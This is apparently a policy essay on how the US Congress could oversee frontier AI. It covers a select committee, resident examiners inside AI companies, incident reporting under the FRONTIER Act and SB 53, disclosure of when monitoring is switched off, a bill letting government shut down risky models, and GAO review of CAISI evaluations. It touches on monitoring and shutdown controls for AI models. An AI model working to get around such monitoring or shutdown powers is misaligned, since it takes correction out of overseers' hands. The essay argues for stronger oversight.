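In November 2026 Senate Democrats were debating how to regulate AI quickly, and one senator proposed a select committee, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), the Center for American Progress calls for one that covers both chambers, because it considers the danger from AI that automates AI research too urgent for the usual process. A select committee in either chamber or both could combine work now split among several committees and employ one technical team. Its founding resolution would need to grant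 it subpoena power, which the House's 2019 climate committee didn't have. It should also have a fixed term and, unlike the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, no duty to help the industry grow.

Marius Hobbhahn proposed to the Senate that examiners work inside AI companies, where they would be present before anything went wrong. The NRC has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s and limits how long each can stay at one site, so that they don't grow too close to the operators. Industry fees cover most of the NRC's costs, but the inspectors work for the government. That is a better model than Boeing's, where the company pays the people who approve its designs on the FAA's behalf. AI examiners would presumably report to an agency, so Congress would still need a right to see what they found.

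Mandatory incident reports are further along. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to submit to independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents to the government, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Those reports could easily go to an agency that doesn't share them with Congress. California's SB 53 partly addresses this problem at the state level. Starting in 2027, the state's emergency office must send the legislature an annual summary of incidents, with the details combined and made anonymous. Federal agencies already have to tell Congress about their own major cybersecurity breaches within seven days. Extending that deadline to AI incidents, and sending the full reports to the relevant committees in confidence, would have given members something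 to investigate while the logs were fresh.

A company can report only what it notices, so one with poor monitoring would look safer than one with good monitoring. The law should also require developers to state how many test runs they reviewed and when monitoring was switched off.

Government testing institutes already have some of the technical staff Congress lacks. Britain's AI Security Institute is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can compete for them. In an emergency, there may be no alternative to relying on these institutes. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes another House bill from July, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The government could not wait eight months for a congressional inquiry before using that power.

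But the institutes answer to ministers or the president, who can keep their findings private, as officials reportedly did with CAISI's model reviews. Congress could require CAISI to send each evaluation to designated committees at the same time as to the Commerce Secretary, and could have GAO examine a few of them every year. GAO already has the right to see an agency's records, so it would need only a modest number of extra specialists. Its reviews would give Congress a second opinion on the tests, but not on anything the companies had kept from CAISI.
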